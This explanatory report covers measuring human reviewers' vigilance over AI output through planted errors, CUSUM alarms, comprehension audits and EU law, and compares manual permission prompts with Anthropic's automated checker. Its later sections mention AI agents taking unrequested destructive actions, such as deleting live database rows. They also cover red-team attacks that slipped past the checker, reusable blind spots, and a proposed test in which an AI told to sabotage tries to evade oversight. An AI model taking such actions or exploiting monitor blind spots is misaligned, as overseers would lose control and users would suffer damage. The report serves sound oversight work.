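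However, the scores overstated how well officers caught real items. Officers caught 79% of the real items in covert tests, and a larger share of the fakes. An organisation should therefore use the catch rate for planted errors to compare periods or people, not to estimate how many real errors its reviewers catch.

The airport's catch rate for fake threats rose over the four years and passed 90%, whereas habituation should have lowered it. Regular tests with instant feedback may have kept the officers alert, or they may have gained skill through training and experience. They may also have learned to recognise the images, since the airport was replacing as few as 10% of them each year. The system also couldn't measure false alarms, because officers reject many bags for other reasons, such as oversized liquids. If officers had become more suspicious of every bag, the catch rate would have risen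 too.

Planting threats can itself make people more watchful. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. When the researchers added trials with feedback, half or all of which contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, with hardly any false alarms. But when people had to look for two different letters, they improved mainly at finding the letter that appeared more often in the added trials.

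If a software team plants only one kind of bug, its reviewers may become very good at finding that bug while their catch rate for everything else stays low. The planted errors should match the variety of mistakes the AI makes, and the best source is the organisation's own collection of errors that got past review. The team should also keep the planting rate constant, because a change in how often errors appear could by itself raise or lower the catch rate.

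### Planting errors without doing harm

Approving a planted error must have no effect. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, only the text on the screen was dangerous, so approving it did no harm. A software team can plant errors in a copy of the code that nobody can merge into the product. A hospital should use old or invented cases, never a current patient's record, because a hurried colleague might act on the false information before anyone removes it.

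Things will still go wrong occasionally, so the organisation needs a second barrier. It can give each planted item a hidden label that blocks the system from carrying it out, and check every day that staff have removed all the previous day's items. Someone on duty should have the full list, so that a reviewer who raises the alarm about a planted security flaw doesn't set off a real emergency response. The organisation should also leave the planted items out of its acceptance rates and out of any data it uses to train the AI.

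After the reviewer decides, the system should tell them that the item was a test and ask them to review the real one. Buser and colleagues warn that airport officers who see threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the system says it contains no fake item. Occasional tests that the system doesn't reveal right away can counteract this.

Staff should know that the organisation plants errors, though not when. The airport officers knew the system was monitoring them. Asking each reviewer for consent is a weak safeguard, because an employee can't easily refuse an employer. It is more useful to agree beforehand, with staff or their representatives, on who may see individual results and what the organisation may use them for.

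Individual scores are also too unreliable to justify punishing anyone after a few tests. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than from luck or the difficulty of their particular tests. At the airport, it took roughly 100 tests per officer to reach a reliability of 0.7. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, which took 214 tests on average. They found that a standard formula accurately predicts how reliability depends on the number of tests. If 100 tests give a reliability of 0.7, the formula gives about 0.32 for 20 tests, so about two-thirds of the variation in reviewers' scores would come from luck or test difficulty.

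Reviewers may also learn to spot the tests. Some of the airport images look artificial, such as a bomb that seems to pass through the solid heel of a shoe. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 officers examine 600 of these images. In about one image in six, the fake lay at an odd angle to the other objects, which made it easier to find. The researchers estimate that without these images, officers would have missed 12.8% of the fakes instead of 11.7%.

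That is a small effect, but reviewers could more easily recognise a planted coding error as a test if, for instance, it came from an unfamiliar account or arrived at the same time every day. If the catch rate for planted errors rises while blind review shows no improvement on real ones, reviewers are probably recognising the tests.

### How many errors to plant

The number depends on how small a decline the organisation wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, it must plant this many errors in each period:

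$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. For a fall from 60% to 40%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 95 planted errors per period. Detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many.

Suppose ten reviewers each handle 100 suggestions a week, and the organisation plants one error per 100 suggestions. It will collect 95 results from the team in just under ten weeks, but would need almost two years to collect as many from one reviewer. Planting errors can therefore reveal a decline across a team within a few months, but a small organisation will rarely be able to prove that one person has declined. Planting many more would make the work unrealistic, because if the AI is wrong 2% of the time, this rate already raises the share of errors that reviewers see by about half.

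### A running alarm

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart lets the organisation detect a decline without waiting to compare two full periods. It updates after every planted error and raises an alarm once the evidence is strong enough.

The chart can be set up to detect the same fall in the catch rate, from 60% to 40%. The total starts at zero, and each miss adds 0.405 and each catch subtracts 0.405, but the total never drops below zero. The 0.405 is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, because a miss is 1.5 times as likely at a 40% catch rate as at a 60% one. Here is how the total changes over ten planted errors.

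| Planted error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | catch | miss | catch | catch | miss | miss | catch | miss | miss | miss |
| Total | 0 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.62 |

The fourth result leaves the total at zero because the total cannot go below zero. If it could, a good first year would push it far below zero, and the reviewers could then miss errors for months before the chart showed a problem.

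To set the alarm limit, the organisation simulates thousands of sequences in which the catch rate stays at 60%, and picks a limit that few of them reach. With a limit of 3.2, four more misses in a row would set off the alarm in this example. If the catch rate stays at 60%, this limit produces one false alarm per 330 planted errors on average. If the catch rate falls to 40%, the alarm comes after about 30 planted errors. At ten planted errors a week, the organisation would get a false alarm roughly every eight months and a real one after about three weeks. A lower limit of 2.4 would cut the average delay to 21 planted errors, but would produce a false alarm every 126 planted errors on average.

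In the chest X-ray project, Luis and colleagues used charts of this kind to check whether the AI had begun to report more or fewer findings. They ran 5,000 simulations for each type of finding and chose limits with about a 5% chance of a false alarm. They also adjusted for patients' age and sex, so that a change in the patients wouldn't look like a change in the AI.

A chart of planted errors needs a similar adjustment for difficulty. If reviewers normally catch an error 95% of the time, missing it is much stronger evidence of decline than missing one they catch only 30% of the time. For an equivalent decline, measured in the odds of a miss, the easy error would add 0.75 to the chart's running score when missed and subtract 0.06 when caught, while the hard one would add 0.18 or subtract 0.63. The organisation can use the baseline to estimate each error's difficulty.

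### Asking people to explain what they approved

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test directly whether anyone still understands the system built from all the approved suggestions. Planted errors don't show this. They designed the audits for companies that develop the most advanced AI.

An independent auditor picks a substantial piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and studies it without telling the team responsible. The auditor then calls the team to a meeting at short notice, so they have little time to cram. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers. Each important part must have at least one person who understands it. If any part doesn't, the company pauses every release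 that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem.

If a share *f* of the company's work would fail an audit, *n* random audits have a 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ chance of finding at least one failure. With a failure rate of 10%, 22 audits would find at least one failure about 90% of the time. If all 22 audits passed, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as one in eight.

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the setup. At roughly 45 auditor hours per audit, the method would take too long for routine changes at most companies. Nobody has tried it yet, so we don't know whether two auditors would agree on a grade or whether the audits would make people review more carefully. A 1996 experiment that Bodkin and colleagues cite gives some reason to expect more careful review,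 since participants who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes a different check, called an oversight effectiveness retrospective. For a random sample of AI-generated work, the company records what kind of human review each piece received, how much AI helped with the review, which defects people found, when they found them and how serious the defects were. It then compares the defect rates of work that received different levels of review.

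This comparison could easily mislead, because companies tend to review their riskiest work most carefully. Suppose 10% of risky changes have a defect and careful review catches half of them, so 5% go into use with a defect. Suppose also that 2% of routine changes have a defect and a quick glance catches none. The carefully reviewed changes then have more than twice the rate of escaped defects, even though only careful review caught any. To avoid this, the company could randomly assign changes of similar risk to quick or careful review.

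The retrospectives also require software that tracks which parts of a document or program came from an AI, and staff to analyse the results regularly. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate the feasibility of the retrospectives as low to moderate and don't report a trial. Bodkin and colleagues object that defects come to light late and that the proposal includes no threshold for how many are too many.

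### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An organisation that deleted its logs after six months couldn't use them to measure a decline in review that took a year.

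Neither article applies yet. A recent amendment set new dates for the rules on high-risk systems, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate, and Bodkin and colleagues point out that Article 14 is vague about how much the overseers must understand.

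The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities explain that a decision still counts as fully automated if someone routinely applies the machine's output without influencing the result. For the review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The European Data Protection Supervisor takes a similar view in its 2025 paper on human oversight.

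A bank could therefore come under these restrictions without changing any written procedure if its loan officers gradually stopped examining the AI's recommendations. To show that its officers influence the results, the bank would need evidence such as blind reviews and catch rates, not just a log of approvals.

### Responding to a falling catch rate

The organisation should decide before launch how far the catch rate can fall before it acts, and who has the authority to slow the work down. Once reviewers have sped up, other people's deadlines start to depend on that speed, and slowing down becomes much harder.

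Cutting unnecessary prompts is usually the best place to start. If reviewers have approved a harmless type of request thousands of times and blind review finds no errors among them, asking again adds little protection and uses up their attention. Suppose one prompt in 100 is dangerous. Removing 80 of the safe ones raises that to one in 20, and people are generally better at finding things that are less rare. The organisation may remove a category that looks safe but occasionally isn't, so it should keep auditing a sample of the requests it no longer sends to reviewers. It can also improve the remaining prompts, for example by showing what a script does instead of only its name.

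Workload limits make sense if reviewers catch fewer errors on busy days, but a limit doesn't reduce the amount of work that arrives. A reviewer with five hours can spend five minutes on each of 60 suggestions. If 150 arrive, the reviewer must either spend two minutes on each or leave 90 for someone else. Without a limit, reviewers deal with the extra work by reading less and don't tell managers. A limit forces managers to choose between hiring more reviewers, slowing the AI down and letting some suggestions through unreviewed.

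Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many of the agents' pull requests. They also suggest showing reviewers how their own approval rate has changed, alongside defects later found in the code. They tested neither idea. Rotation should help if reviewers have become habituated and recover after a break, but it won't help if the whole team has too much to do or has lost skill. Rotation also gives some reviews to people who know the code less well. An organisation can test rotation with little effort by comparing reviewers' catch rates on planted errors just before and just after a few weeks away from the AI.

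### Replacing people with an automated check

For some decisions, the better response to weakening review may be to stop asking people for approval. Anthropic has done this with most permission prompts in Claude Code, where an automated checker now blocks actions that seem destructive or irreversible, or that could send data outside the user's systems.

The strongest argument for the change is how badly people did this task. In Anthropic's study, the checker did so much better than the testers that it could be far less accurate in real use and still beat them.

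Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated checker in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated checker.

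These percentages can't show how much safer the checker is, because they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose people run the same number of sessions in each mode, and 63 sessions in each cause serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, 6.3% of those are harmful. If they flag 2,625 sessions with the checker, perhaps because they also flag blocked actions, 2.4% are harmful, even though the two modes did equal harm.

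The users also differed, because people had to choose the automated mode at the time. Those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, which would exaggerate the checker's advantage. But those who chose the checker may have given the agent longer tasks, where more can go wrong in each session, which would hide some of the checker's advantage. The grading is also a problem, because an AI grader may miss the same kinds of harm as an AI checker. A fairer test would randomly assign users to a mode and have people grade a random sample of all sessions, not just flagged ones.

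An automated checker needs oversight of its own. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's checker with artificial attacks, and Anthropic used the results to reduce the share of attacks the checker missed from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Because an update can make the checker miss attacks it used to catch, the organisation has to test every new version.

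A checker's errors may also be more systematic than people's. A developer who misses a dangerous command today might notice it tomorrow, or a colleague might. A checker with a blind spot will probably let the same kind of command through every time, for every customer, and an attacker who finds the blind spot can keep using it.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding of AI systems without proof that it is adequate. That is a good reason to keep people responsible for understanding the work as a whole. It only weakly supports asking them to approve every command, since approving hundreds of prompts doesn't give anyone that understanding. Human approval is more worthwhile for rare decisions with serious consequences. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and its checker hands control back to the user after it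 blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

The case for fully replacing human reviewers is much weaker for decisions about loans or jobs. People may catch more errors in these decisions than in permission prompts, the person affected may deserve an explanation from someone who can change the result, and the law may require human involvement.

The methods for monitoring human reviewers also work for a software checker. The organisation can plant dangerous commands, track the misses on a CUSUM chart, and have people rejudge a random sample of what the checker allowed and blocked. Planting is easier with software, because the organisation can run thousands of tests overnight without consulting or tiring staff. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes a harder test, in which an AI told to sabotage the work tries to get past oversight in an isolated copy of the company's systems.

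Automation may also shift work to a later review. Anthropic reports that business customers who use the automated mode produce about 25% more pull requests. If the same people review them in the same total time, each pull request gets about 20% less time. A company that switches to the checker should therefore start measuring its pull request reviewers' catch rate before the switch.
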